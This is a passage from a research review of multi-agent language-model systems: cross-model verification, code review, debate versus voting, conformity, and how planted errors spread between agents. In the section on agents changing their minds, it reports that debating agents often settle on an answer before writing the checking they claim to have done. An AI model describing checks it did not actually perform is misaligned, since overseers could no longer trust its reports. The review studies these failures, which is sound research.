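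A simple explanation for the result is that a model that misreads an image once will probably misread it the same way again. The verifiers worked in a fresh context and did not know who had written the answers, so they could not have been influenced by remembering that they wrote an answer or by favoring a known author. A fresh context removes the obstacle that Tsui found to models correcting errors in their own replies, but it does not change how a model reads an image.

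A model can appear to prefer its own answers when the real problem is question difficulty, because it tends to make errors on hard questions and also judges anyone's answers to them poorly. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controls for this by comparing models of similar ability. On a set of competition maths problems, 99% of the measured self-preference disappeared. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, a clear preference remained in 7 of 11 models. A verifier from another family may therefore offer more protection against this particular bias on knowledge questions than on maths.

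### What reasoning training does to checking

Lu and colleagues also compared Qwen models before and after reasoning training. The training raised Qwen3 models' average accuracy at solving problems by 35 points and Qwen2.5 models' by 8. Both families became more likely to accept wrong answers when verifying their own work, and they gained less from verifying it. They got better at verifying other families' work, with Qwen3 improving more.

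The researchers suggest that reasoning models check their answers before anyone asks them to. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already corrected the errors it could find, a second check by the same model will find little, but a model from another family may still find errors the first one missed.

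This explanation is plausible, but the phrases show only that a model wrote words associated with checking. The rise in accuracy alone would reduce the gain from self-checking. For example, if training raised a solver's accuracy from 55% to 90% while it still accepted 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the gain would fall from 30 points to less than 8. But the rise in accuracy cannot explain the increase in wrong answers accepted. That increase might occur because the errors that survive a model's own checks are presumably those that look right to it.

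Developers can train models specifically to check solutions, so the gains from self-checking don't have to be small. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models trained this way judged their own solutions much more accurately and also became good at judging another model's.

In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) trained models to work out step by step what a program would print. A trained model wrote several solutions to a programming problem, predicted the output of each on the sample tests in the problem statement, and submitted the one it expected to pass the most tests. This raised the share of correct solutions by up to 5.5 points without running any code. The model had already seen the sample tests when it wrote the solutions, so the improvement came from using that information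 better.

### Answers that are easier to check than to produce

In Lu and colleagues' tests, gains were largest on logic formulas, Sudoku and both sets of maths problems. Logic formulas and Sudoku can take a long search to solve, but solutions are easier to check. Checking a finished Sudoku grid only means looking for repeated numbers in each row, column and box. Gains were smaller on matrix multiplication, since the obvious way to check a product is to calculate it again.

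Gains were also lower on everyday knowledge, science and academic subjects. To judge whether an answer about a chemical reaction is right, a model needs much the same knowledge as it would to answer the question itself. The same is usually true of factual notes, such as the one about 1,200 registrations.

Knowledge questions can still look easy to check if the test's wrong answers are implausible. *The Future of Facts* (2026) gives the example of a false statement about France's capital, which is far easier to spot if it names a fruit, such as a banana, than if it names another city, such as London. An agent's own factual mistakes are usually like the London example, because models produce answers that seem plausible.

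Jin and colleagues studied checks that are no easier than the original task, using questions about details such as which side of the body a scan shows or how many abnormalities are visible. The models accepted 71% of wrong answers on average. A verifier can't go along with a wrong answer it doesn't see, but when the researchers hid the answer and had the same model solve the problem again, it still produced the same or a compatible error 79% of the time.

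The researchers then had the model turn each disagreement between the new solution and an answer it had accepted into one small question about the image. A fresh copy of the model answered that question without seeing either solution, and its observation decided whether the original answer stood. This caught only 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted and rejected 12.1% of the right ones, but it somewhat separated right answers from wrong ones without a second model. A verifier seems to do better with a narrow question whose answer would settle the matter than with a request to judge the whole answer again.

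### Second models as reviewers of code and documents

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) reused the 30 texts and programs with 150 planted errors from the earlier study of fresh sessions, and added models from other developers as reviewers. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the material. One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7%.

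GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. On the 29 items that allowed a fair comparison, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored no higher than Claude's own. In the main comparison, Claude and GPT-5.4 both missed the same 65 of the 150 errors. If they had missed errors independently, together they would have found about 64% instead of 56.7%.

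On technical documents, every reviewer from another developer outscored every form of review by Claude, but on code, Claude's fresh review scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4's. A reviewer from another developer also has its own gaps in knowledge, and Song attributes 187 of 1,995 false alarms to such gaps. Most of these 187 were complaints that a real feature or tool did not exist.

The measurements have a flaw that could favour the mixed pair. Song's software credited a reviewer partly for using the same words as the Korean description of the planted error. In the run behind the main comparison, 20 of Claude's 30 fresh reviews were in English, while most of the other reviews were in Korean. The software may therefore have failed to count some of the errors that Claude found.

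Planted errors also differ from the ones a model makes itself. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that a test of a verifier must use the solver's own errors, because these may include some that the verifier nearly always accepts. Suppose a verifier always accepts a fifth of the solver's wrong answers and has a 5% chance of accepting each of the others, so that it accepts 24% overall. About 20% of wrong answers would then pass three checks, because repeated checks never catch the ones the verifier always accepts. If its verdicts were independent, only 1.4% would pass. With a solver that is right 60% of the time and checks that each accept 90% of right answers, 84.5% of the answers that pass all three checks would be right. The figure after a single check would be 84.9%, because each extra check also rejects some right answers.

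*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) uses errors that models made naturally and lets the reviewer change the program. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed programs by GPT-5.5, it fixed 26 failing programs and broke 5 working ones. When GPT-5.5 reviewed programs by Claude, it fixed 3 and broke 13, leaving fewer working programs than before the review. Claude's reviews of its own programs did not help either. Starting accuracy matters here, as it does in self-correction. Claude was the stronger programmer, so GPT-5.5 had fewer failures to fix and more working programs to break.

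A system can avoid this damage by letting the reviewer only accept or reject. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten recent models in that role. Each judged 1,090 pairs of programs, one wrong and one correct, written by the same model for the same request. Seven lenient reviewers, including four Claude models, accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong programs. Three strict ones, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6, rejected 41 to 58% of the correct programs. The reviewers accepted the correct program and rejected the wrong one in only 4 to 19% of pairs. No reviewer's acceptance rate was more than 15 points higher for correct programs than for wrong ones. If a solver is right 60% of the time and a reviewer accepts 95% of its correct programs and 80% of its wrong ones, about 64% of the accepted programs are correct, a gain of only 4 points.

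Models do much better when the task is to list likely bugs in a proposed change to a program. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports that the five most important findings of Claude Opus 5 included 71.9% of the bugs that people had identified before or after accepting the change, up from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures don't count false alarms, so a model could score well on them and still judge whole programs poorly. The models were less successful in large industrial projects, where fewer bugs were visible in the change itself. Finding the others required specialist knowledge, more reading of the surrounding code, or evidence from running the program.

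## Experiments comparing debate, voting and separate revision

A reviewer judges another agent's answer, whereas agents in a debate also revise their own. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, by Yilun Du and colleagues, introduced the debate procedure in 2023, and later experiments have mostly kept its outline.

Several agents, usually copies of one model, first answer a question separately. In each later round, every agent receives the question, its own latest response and the others' responses, including their reasoning, and writes a new response. All agents revise at the same time, so each one reads only what the others wrote in the previous round. After a few rounds, the most common answer is taken as the final one.

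Researchers hoped that agents would find one another's mistakes. Suppose three agents calculate a conference's catering bill and two of them forget a discount. A vote on their first answers gives the wrong total. In a debate, the two may read the third agent's working, notice the omission and correct their figures. But the third agent may instead drop the discount because it is outnumbered.

### How much of the gain comes from voting

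Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debate with a vote on the agents' first answers. They ran five copies of a model on seven tests covering arithmetic, school maths, medicine, formal logic, two kinds of everyday reasoning, and choosing the more helpful or harmless of two texts. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% when one agent answered once, 76.9% with a vote and 73.8% in the best debate setting. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9% in the same three conditions. The vote used five answers per question, and the debates used at least fifteen.

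With Qwen, voting's lead comes entirely from the arithmetic test, where voting scored 99% and the best debate setting scored 76%. Excluding that test, voting averages 73.2% and debate 73.4%. With Llama, voting stays about two points ahead even when arithmetic is excluded.

Longer debates did not help. Qwen's average score fell from 73.8% after two rounds of revision to 71.1% after three and 70.5% after five. A version in which one central agent combined the others' responses scored at most 66.7%, which is lower than a single agent's score.

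Choi and colleagues also found a possible reason earlier studies favoured debate. Software has to pick the final answer out of each response, and it sometimes misses a correct one. With the extraction method from earlier work, Qwen scored 75.3% on school maths with debate and 67.0% with voting. When the researchers told the agents to end with the answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%. Some of debate's earlier advantage may therefore have come from debating agents writing answers that the software could extract.

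### Why exchanging answers may not help

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model in which an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with a count of three for the right answer and two for a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5. When it reads a round of answers, including its own, it adds one to the matching count for each answer it reads.

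Suppose five agents all start with these counts. On average, three of their five answers are right. Each agent then has 3 + 3 = 6 counts for the right answer and 2 + 2 = 4 for the wrong one, so its probability of being right is still 0.6. In a particular debate, four answers might be right, which raises the probability to 0.7, or only two, which lowers it to 0.5. On average, these changes cancel out exactly.

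The general proof takes the same steps. Let $A$ be an agent's total count, $p$ its probability of giving the right answer, $n$ the number of answers it reads and $c$ the number of those that are right. Its new probability is

$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{pA+c}{A+n}.$$

If the agents it reads are also right with probability $p$ on average, the expected value of $c$ is $np$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{new}}]=\frac{pA+np}{A+n}=p.$$

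A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. The condition about the other agents holds when identical agents all read one another. It can fail when each agent reads only some of the others, because their beliefs may then drift apart.

The proof concerns the accuracy of a single agent, not of the final vote. In the example, a vote among the five first answers is right with probability 0.683. After the agents read each other's answers once, all five share the same new belief, which is higher in some debates and lower in others. Each agent is still right with probability 0.6 on average, but the vote is now right with probability 0.667. The exchange makes the agents more likely to be wrong together, so the vote corrects fewer errors.

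### Whether agents only count answers

In the model, agents count the answers they read and ignore the reasons. If agents could tell good arguments from bad ones, a right answer would add more to their beliefs than a wrong one, and accuracy would rise from round to round.

Choi and colleagues tracked the individual agents' average accuracy over five rounds and describe it as essentially flat. For Qwen, this is true of four tests, but accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic and by four to five points on arithmetic and school maths. The published series also seems to begin after the first exchange. On arithmetic it starts at 54%, whereas a single agent averaged 81%, so most of the drop apparently happened before the series begins. Part of that drop could be an artefact of the 512-token limit on responses, which may have cut off some answers.

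*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly what agents respond to. After an agent read a message from a peer who disagreed with it, the researchers measured how probable the peer's answer was relative to the agent's own earlier answer. With Qwen3.5-9B, the peer's final-answer line alone typically multiplied this ratio by about 1.8, the reasoning without that line by 3.7, and the full message by 7. The reasoning may still have given the answer away, since the researchers removed only the last line, but agents clearly do more than count final answers.

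The apparent author of a message also mattered. When the researchers presented a peer's text, word for word, as the agent's own earlier response, the ratio rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. Moving the text to another place in the prompt had almost no effect. In a separate test, describing the peer as having a strong rather than a poor track record on similar questions raised the ratio by a factor of 1.8 to 6.7.

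The counting model is therefore wrong about how agents update, but its conclusion can still be roughly right, because an agent that responds to reasons may respond to bad ones as readily as to good ones. Debate raises individual accuracy only if right agents' arguments persuade more often than wrong agents' arguments, after adjusting for the number of each.

Choi and colleagues tried to create that advantage artificially. In one version, an agent that had given the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. Qwen's average rose to 82.9% after five rounds, well above the vote's score. But this rule requires knowing the correct answers, as did the early self-correction experiments that Huang and colleagues criticised. Two practical versions used the majority answer in place of the correct one. In one, agents kept an answer that matched the previous round's majority. In the other, they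 adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. The better of their averages was 76.3%, which is higher than ordinary debate but slightly below the 76.9% from taking the vote at the start.

### Ten agents that talk and ten that do not

Unlike a vote on first answers, separate revision gives each agent a second attempt. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna compared separate revision with debate. In both conditions, ten copies of a model answered each question, revised twice and then voted, so the experiment tests the effect of communication between agents, not the effect of using ten agents instead of one. A third condition gave agents other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether extra text alone affects the result.

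The researchers used two tests. GSM-Hard has school maths problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard has multiple-choice questions on college physics and maths, formal logic, econometrics and accounting.

| Model and test | One agent, one answer | Debate | Separate revision | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
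| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

Debate scored below separate revision in every row, although it used more tokens. Llama's differences could be due to chance. Qwen's six-point gap on MMLU-Hard is also uncertain, because it comes from three runs on the same 100 questions, in which debate scored 63%, 65% and 54%. When the researchers sampled more varied answers, debate scored 61.7% and separate revision 60.0%. Qwen's result on GSM-Hard is more reliable because it comes from 1,017 questions and varied by less than two points between runs.

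On that test, the average debating agent was more accurate than the average agent revising alone, at 56.1% compared with 54.0%. But voting added 7.0 points for the separate agents and only 2.7 for the debaters, so the separate agents finished ahead. The same reversal occurred with Llama on both tests. Lorenz and colleagues found a similar pattern among their students.

Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute much of debate's poor results to conformity, meaning that agents adopt the majority's answer because it is the majority's. By the end of the debates on MMLU-Hard, 85.5% of Qwen agents held the answer that had been most common among their peers. That figure overstates conformity, because it seems to include agents that had held the answer all along or moved to it for good reasons. The average share of agents that gave the winning answer is a better indication, and it was 90.1% after debate and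 81.7% after separate revision. Letting each agent read two peers instead of nine lowered the share to 81.6% and more than halved the cost, but accuracy stayed at 60.7%.

Ministral's sharp drop in accuracy on GSM-Hard had a different cause. Agents that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading their peers' responses, yet the teams agreed less than they did after separate revision. Showing the model reasoning about unrelated problems also lowered its accuracy, though by less. It seems to have trouble carrying out a calculation correctly when its input contains a lot of other reasoning.

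The limit on response length again affected the results. In an initial run of MMLU-Hard with at most 350 tokens per response, 82% of Ministral's responses in the last round of debate ended before the final answer. Debate scored 40.7% and separate revision 67.0%. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the gap shrank from 26 points to 3.

To compare many agents with one, Bertalanič and Fortuna gave a single agent a much larger token allowance and told it to work carefully and verify its answer. On MMLU-Hard, this agent outscored ten debating agents with all three models, reaching 66.7% with Qwen, 70.0% with Ministral and 46.7% with Llama. The single Qwen agent used 619 tokens per question, compared with 17,401 for the debate. But on GSM-Hard it scored only 43.5%, compared with 61.0% for ten agents revising separately.

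The instructions for the first answer complicate this comparison because they required concise answers of at most four lines, while the single agent with the larger allowance could reason at length. Some of the improvement from revision may also have come from having more room to reason. Huang and colleagues found the same problem with weak first prompts.

### When agents change their minds

In debate transcripts, an agent often appears to consider the others' arguments, find a fault in its own and change its answer as a result. Batra and colleagues tested whether the agent reaches the new answer through this written reasoning. They compared debates among three copies of a model with a control in which the same agents revised their answers alone for the same number of rounds.

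The researchers took responses in which an agent had changed its answer and cut each one off at various points. They then added the opening words of the final-answer line and recorded which option the model gave the highest probability. The earliest cut came after the agent had read the other agents' messages but before it had written anything. If the most probable option already matches the agent's final answer, the written reasoning probably did not produce the change.

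When Qwen3.5-9B agents changed their answers, the forced answer matched the later one in 65.4% of changes during debate and 22.3% when agents revised alone. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma-4-E4B. Qwen's gap remained when neutral filler was inserted before the forced answer, so the gap does not depend on the agent having written nothing before that answer.

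Part of the gap is to be expected, because an agent in a debate has usually just read the new answer in its peers' messages, while an agent revising alone has to work it out. Deciding early is also not necessarily careless, since the agent has read its peers' arguments as well as their answers. But the result does make an agent's statement that it checked a peer's calculation and agrees weaker evidence, because the agent may have settled on its conclusion before doing any of the checking it describes.

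### More agreement on wrong answers

Batra and colleagues ran these debates on 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgement and safety. They could also measure how often the group was right on the 1,700 questions that had a reference answer. Some of those answers are facts, while others specify behaviour, such as refusing a dangerous request.

After three rounds of revision, debate was 1.2 points more accurate than a vote on the agents' first answers with both Qwen (89.2% against 88.0%) and Gemma. Llama's gain of 0.5 points could be due to chance. These figures exclude numerical questions and questions where the software could not read an agent's answer. Including the questions with unreadable answers would have raised debate's advantage to about three points, mostly because unreadable first answers would have counted against the vote.

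Even the smaller gain may overstate the benefit of debate. *Who Convinced Whom?* describes the vote as matched in computation, but the vote used three answers per question, while each debate produced twelve. A vote over twelve answers might have closed the gap, as the larger vote did in Huang and colleagues' comparison. Debate had a clear advantage over separate revision for the same number of rounds only with Llama, whose accuracy fell when its agents revised alone.

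Debate had a more consistent effect on unanimous errors, in which all three agents gave the same wrong answer. With Qwen, these errors occurred on 9.8% of all questions after debate and 6.6% after separate revision. With Llama, the figures were 19.2% and 11.8%. With Gemma, the share rose by 3.6 points. When Llama agents answered knowledge questions, unanimous errors were about twice as common after debate, at 22.9% compared with 11.0%. The group's accuracy on these questions was 71.6%, lower than the 75.7% from a vote on its first answers.

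This makes errors harder to notice. The published totals imply that about 91% of the Qwen groups' wrong answers after debate were unanimous, as were about 86% of the Llama groups'. A system that asked a person for help only when its agents disagreed would have missed these unanimous errors.

The group usually settled on the answer that most agents gave at the start. When the first answers split two to one and the group later became unanimous, it chose the original majority's answer 73 to 83% of the time, depending on the model. When the first majority was wrong, debates ended with all agents agreeing on that wrong answer 76% of the time with both Qwen and Llama. With separate revision, this happened 54% of the time with Qwen and 43% with Llama.

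In longer debates, the agents became almost interchangeable. After twelve rounds, 94 to 99% of the groups that had disagreed at first were unanimous, compared with about 36% of groups whose agents revised alone. On the disputed questions with reference answers, the three debating agents had 1.02 to 1.07 effective votes, while agents that revised alone had 1.70 to 2.10.

The answer that agents reach through debate may still be more reliable than one agent's first answer, because they have pooled what they know. But if three agents have discussed a registration figure and now all support it, their agreement should carry about as much weight as one agent's report.

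### Conditions under which debate does better

All of these debates used copies of one model, ordinary sampling and unfiltered messages. Changing those conditions can improve the results.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, made the starting answers more varied. They sampled ten answers instead of five and kept the set of five with the most distinct answers. This made a right answer more likely to be among those debated, which matters because agents can hardly adopt a right answer that nobody has proposed. It does not change how agents update their answers.

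The method needs no training, and it beat a vote on ordinary first answers in 11 of 16 comparisons, covering two models and eight sets of questions. It lost by more than two points with both models on the full MMLU test, the broadest of the eight. A drawback of selecting for variety is that when nine of ten sampled answers are right and agree, the procedure still makes sure that the wrong one is considered.

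Zhu and colleagues also had agents state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. In the counting model, stating confidence helps if more confident answers add more counts and are more often right. For example, an agent might start with three counts for the right answer and two for the wrong one, then read three right answers and two wrong ones. If each right answer adds 1.5 counts and each wrong one adds 1, the agent ends with 7.5 of its 11.5 counts on the right answer, and its probability of being right rises from 0.60 to 0.65. The effect resembles the one Becker found in people.

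Models are poor at judging how confident to be in their answers unless they are trained to do it. On GSM-Hard, Bertalanič and Fortuna's Qwen agents gave an average confidence of 99.1 out of 100 when their first answers were right and 97.6 when they were wrong. Zhu and colleagues trained their models with rewards for correct answers and for stating confidence that matched their accuracy. Combined with varied starting answers, this training beat voting in all 16 comparisons, by 0.2 to 7.1 points. The largest gain was on formal logic, where Qwen scored 61.9%, compared with 54.8% for voting.

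The comparison is uneven because the vote used an untrained model and far fewer answers. To isolate the effect of stated confidence, the researchers trained another version to produce right answers from the group's responses, without rewarding accurate confidence. When both versions started from varied answers, the one with stated confidence did better in 15 of 16 comparisons, though often by less than a point. This is better evidence that knowing how sure the others are can help a debate. The gains also carried over to two sets of questions not used in training.

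Another way to improve a debate is to choose which messages agents read. *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) added an agent that selects the responses that differ most from one another and from the majority. The system passes these on word for word. If two agents answer A and one answers B, the two that chose A read only the case for B, so that repeated arguments for A don't outweigh it. The agent that chose B still sees all the responses. Agents also see the previous round's majority answer and a score for each response, based on the probabilities the model assigned to the words it wrote.

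| Model | Vote | Standard debate | Debate with selected messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.9% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4% | 54.3% | 64.0% |
| Falcon3-7B | 73.3% | 72.2% | 74.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5% | 68.9% | 71.1% |

These figures are averages over six tests that Choi and colleagues had also used. Debate with selected messages scored 1 to 6 points higher than the vote with all four models. Standard debate also scored higher than the vote with two of them, so the vote's advantage in Choi and colleagues' experiments does not hold for every model and set-up. Nguyen and colleagues also tested some of the additions separately. When agents saw only the majority answer or only the scores, the average was lower than with the full method for every model, which suggests that the selection itself matters.

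Teams of different models have given mixed results. Bertalanič and Fortuna combined five Llama agents with five Ministral agents, and the team scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard after debate and 50.0% after separate revision. This 12-point gain is the largest benefit from debate in any of these experiments, although it comes from one run of 100 questions. Debates among copies of Llama or Ministral alone reached only 39.3% and 20.7%. On MMLU-Hard, debate lowered the mixed team's score from 54.5% to 48.0%. A team of Qwen and Llama agents scored 33.7% on GSM-Hard after debate, far below the 58.8% for Qwen agents alone, so adding weaker members can reduce accuracy more than their variety improves it. Bertalanič and Fortuna cite earlier work by Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, who found that debate could reduce accuracy even when the stronger models outnumbered the weaker ones.

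Giving copies of one model different roles is a simpler way to create variety. Choi and colleagues told Qwen agents to act as a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician or a programmer. On medical questions, debate scored 84.2% and voting scored 82.4%. With a similar set of roles on school maths, the best debate scored 89.0% and voting scored 93.7%.

Debate seems to help more on difficult questions. Zhu and colleagues compared 62 sets of questions and found that the harder sets produced more varied first answers and tended to gain more from debate. For individual questions, however, the number of different first answers barely predicted the gain from debate (the correlation was 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama).

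A system can still avoid most of the computation that debate requires by holding one only when the first answers differ, since agents that already agree have no rival answer to examine. Batra and colleagues' results give some idea of what happens on the remaining questions. When Llama's groups split two to one and later agreed on the right answer, they had overturned the first majority 36% of the time, compared with 20% when they agreed on a wrong answer. Changes of majority therefore tended to go in the right direction with Llama, but with Qwen the figure was 24% in both cases.

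### Larger models and reasoning models

Most of these experiments used models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the best current systems. The few tests on larger models gave similar results. Choi and colleagues gave three GPT-4 agents four tests, and the agents' scores with voting and with one round of debate differed by at most one percentage point. With Qwen2.5-32B on school maths, voting scored 94.3% and the best debate 94.0%.

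Bertalanič and Fortuna also tried Qwen2.5-32B, on 100 problems from GSM-Hard. It scored 58.6% with debate and 63.0% with separate revision. On average, 96.5% of the agents in a debate ended with the same answer, and no team changed its answer in the last round. The larger model reached agreement faster than the 7-billion-parameter version but was no more accurate after debating.

Debate did better with a small reasoning model. Ten copies of Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 90% on MMLU-Hard after debate, 87% after separate revision and 86% with a vote on their first answers. On GSM-Hard, debate was slightly behind both alternatives. Its lead over separate revision on MMLU-Hard was only three questions out of 100, but the agents also behaved differently from ordinary models. They changed their answers in only 2 to 6% of cases, and on MMLU-Hard they changed about five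 times as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Debate needs this asymmetry, and stronger reasoning models might show it more clearly, since they may be better at telling a sound argument from one that merely comes from the majority.

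## Experiments that plant an error in messages or shared notes

When two agents in a debate give the same wrong answer, it is hard to tell whether one persuaded the other or both made the same mistake independently. Researchers can separate these cases by inserting a statement they know is false into a message or a set of notes, then counting how many agents repeat it or rely on it. In the conference example, they might write 1,200 registrations in the first agent's notes and see whether the agent that books the hall asks for 1,200 seats. Running the same task without the false statement shows what the team would have done anyway.

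### What counts as adopting an error

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as having adopted a false statement if its output implies the statement, or if its conclusion or action would no longer hold without the statement. An agent that writes "1,200 looks wrong" has not adopted the figure, because it mentions it only to reject it. An agent that orders 1,200 lunches may have adopted it, even if it never mentions registrations. Searching the agents' messages for the false statement would wrongly count the first agent and could miss the second.

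The planted statement is a single claim, small enough to check on its own. It may contradict the facts or go beyond the available evidence, as when an agent reports that the organisers confirmed a figure they never mentioned. The agents count as having reached a false consensus only if the share of them that hold the claim stays above a chosen level for several rounds in a row.

### An equation for the spread

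Xie and colleagues borrow their model from the study of epidemics. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ holds the error in round $t$. In the next round, the probability is

$$s_i(t+1)=(1-\delta)\,s_i(t)+\bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where the product runs over all agents $j$ whose messages agent $i$ reads. The adoption rate $\beta$ is the probability that a message from an agent with the error leads the reader to adopt it. The correction rate $\delta$ is the probability that an agent drops the error before the next round, whether it forgets it, notices the mistake or checks an outside source. The first term covers agents that already had the error and kept it. The square bracket is the probability that at least one message passes the error on.

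The researchers estimated an adoption rate of 0.37 and a correction rate of 0.025 for teams in which every agent reads every other agent's messages. Suppose five such agents each start with a 20% chance of holding the error. An agent without the error reads four messages, and the probability that none of them passes it on is $(1-0.37\times0.2)^4\approx0.735$, so the agent adopts the error with probability 0.265. An agent's overall chance of holding the error in the next round is therefore $0.975\times0.2+0.8\times0.265\approx0.41$. This chance rises to 0.68, 0.88 and 0.95 over the following three rounds.

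A simpler condition shows whether a rare error will grow at first. When all the probabilities are small, the bracket is close to $\beta$ times the sum of the $s_j$. In a fully connected team of $n$ agents, that sum is $(n-1)s$, so each round multiplies the probability by about $1-\delta+\beta(n-1)$. The error grows if

$$\beta(n-1)>\delta.$$

With an adoption rate of 0.37, three agents would need a correction rate above 0.74 for the error to shrink from the start. Four agents would need a rate above 1.11, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. Each additional reader raises the requirement by 0.37. This assumes that agents give each message the same weight however many they read, which may not hold in a large team.

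For other patterns of communication, $n-1$ is replaced by the network's spectral radius, which measures how strongly the network can multiply something that circulates in it. The spectral radius is 2 for a coordinator who exchanges messages with four workers, and 0 for a one-way chain, where nothing returns to an earlier agent. The condition therefore never predicts growth in a chain, but that doesn't make a chain safe, because an error can easily travel down it. Xie and colleagues estimated an adoption rate of 0.92 for chains, which gives an error a $0.92^3\approx0.78$ chance of surviving three handovers in a single pass.

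The estimated rates also come from tests with a very artificial error. Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a random codeword and counted an agent as affected if its output contained it. They ran 20 trials of five rounds for each communication pattern. A codeword is neither true nor false, so the agents had no reason to correct it and could repeat it without believing anything.

Dividing $\beta(n-1)$ by $\delta$ gives a rough equivalent of an epidemic's reproduction number, the average number of new cases that each case causes. For the codeword among five agents, it is $1.48/0.025\approx59$. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) had six agents discuss 1,317 factual questions over five rounds and estimated a reproduction number of 1.08 for their false claims. The two calculations may not be strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that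 the codeword's rates greatly overstate how easily ordinary mistakes spread.

### Results in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues also planted a meaningful error, an outdated notice that a data source had moved, in teams built with six common software frameworks. Each team had three or four agents, including reviewers. By the end, every agent had adopted the error in five of the frameworks, and an average of 89.2% had in the sixth, LangChain. The error spread from one agent to the next in chains, and it reached nearly all agents within three messages when they shared one conversation.

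The notice was part of the first agent's standing instructions, which models learn to follow, so the test is weak evidence of how agents treat another agent's casual mistake. When the researchers put a plainly worded false claim in an ordinary message, it rarely reached the team's final output. The main exception was MetaGPT, a framework in which agents pass documents down a chain. There, the claim reached the final output in 46.7% of runs on multi-step maths problems.

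How far an error spread also depended on which agent was misinformed. In CrewAI and LangGraph, two frameworks where a coordinator directs the workers, an error planted with the coordinator reached every agent. An error planted with a worker affected an average of 15.9% of agents in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. One worker in a team of four is already 25% of the agents, so these errors can rarely have spread. The coordinator's influence resembles that of the best-connected person in Becker's networks.

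Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse the longer they last. As evidence, they report that a correction at the second step came after an average of 1.0 rounds of affected work, and a correction at the sixth step after 3.9. That count would rise with delay even if every correction worked perfectly, so it indicates how much work the team may have to redo but not whether the agents resisted the correction.

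### When later agents repair an error

Errors can shrink as answers pass from one agent to the next. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had two or three models answer prompts on ten topics in sequence, with each model reading all the earlier answers. They scored answers from 0 to 1 for unsupported or incorrect claims. In chains of three, the score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Most of these errors were the models' own rather than planted.

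The researchers also matched claims in each answer with the closest claims in the next.

| What happened to the claim | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| The error remained | 21.3% |
| The error became weaker | 19.4% |
| The next agent deleted the claim | 11.4% |
| The error became worse | 7.3% |
| The next agent spoiled or removed a correct claim | 3.8% |
| The meaning changed in some other way | 1.6% |

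Agents corrected errors much more often than they amplified them, but part of the improvement came from leaving content out. Factual accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.9% along the three-agent chains. An agent that deletes a doubtful sentence lowers the error score without supplying the right fact, and it may also delete correct sentences.

The main comparison also mixes the effect of an agent's position with the effect of its model. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always answered first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B third, so the score could have fallen only because Llama-3-70B makes fewer unsupported claims. In a separate test that varied the order, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it answered first and 0.33 to 0.34 when it answered last, so reading the others' answers seems to have helped. Its accuracy was about 79% in both positions.

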